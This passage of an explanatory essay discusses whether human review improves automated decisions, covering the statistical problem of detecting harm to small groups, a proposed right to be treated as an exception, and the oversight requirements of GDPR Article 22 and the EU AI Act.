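The example also shows how hard the condition is to check. There were only 49 men under 30, so the increase in their error rate is only one or two people. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the harm also appeared in data the model had not learned from, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If a system made no difference to any of 20 groups, about half would still look worse off in a study. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a statistical test for each group, with a correction for the number of tests. The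 organisation also has to decide whether to use the system until someone shows that it harms a group, or wait for evidence that every group gains. For small groups, that choice may determine whether the system is used, because the data will seldom show harm or gain.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan put the burden on the organisation, for individuals as well as groups. They argue that a decision-maker should not assume a rule suits a particular person just because it performs well on average. Before imposing a serious harm on someone, the decision-maker should take reasonable care to rule out that this person is an exception. The greater the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker has to be.

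They compare this to a 1976 decision in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. But they don't think more facts about a person are always enough. Even someone who knew everything about a newborn could not justify locking it up for life on a prediction that it would commit murder, because too much about its future would remain uncertain.

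A person can claim the right without proving that the rule made a mistake, which a jailed defendant can never do. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong even those who got the sentence they deserved. But people can't claim to be exceptions just because they dislike a decision. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American discrimination law. The person first shows that the organisation gave too little thought to the possible harm, the person's circumstances or the uncertainty of the prediction. The organisation can reply that a different decision would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person can then propose a practical alternative.

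This argument is strong when one option is clearly the cautious one, such as releasing a defendant who is probably harmless. It is less useful to a doctor who could do equal harm by treating or not treating. Also, if caseworkers err more often than the system on claims like theirs, claimants who obtain a human decision are more likely to get a wrong one.

Critics argue that exceptions bring back the mistakes the system was meant to prevent. They also worry that a claimant who has a lawyer or writes well is more likely to get a second look than someone with an equally strong case who doesn't know how to ask for one. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' ability to escape the AI decisions that apply to everyone else.

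But removing exceptions can hurt disadvantaged people too. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses a study of tenant screening by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon. According to the review, discretion can lead to discrimination, but an exception is sometimes the only way for someone with a disqualifying past to get a loan or a home. The study also found that exceptions can be built into the rules instead of granted as one-off favours. That answers much of the worry about privilege. If the benefits office sends every claim from someone who has worked abroad to a caseworker, the claimant doesn't need to complain, or even to know that the system does badly on such claims.

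### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having an employee sign the refusal may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

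The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and the courts. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

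Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation postponed the main deadline for these uses to 2 December 2027 but left the human oversight duty unchanged. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the law is expected to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the recent changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

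Neither law requires evidence that the human does better than the system. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires providers to tell users, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how well human overseers perform for the same groups. A well-trained judge with full authority to override a risk score could satisfy the law while doing worse than the score.

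Human review may be worth having even if it adds errors, for reasons such as giving people a hearing and making someone answerable for the decision. An organisation that also relies on it for accuracy has to collect its own evidence of whether it reduces errors. The benefits office could meet all its oversight duties and still not know that its caseworkers were correcting 220 errors a year and making 520.
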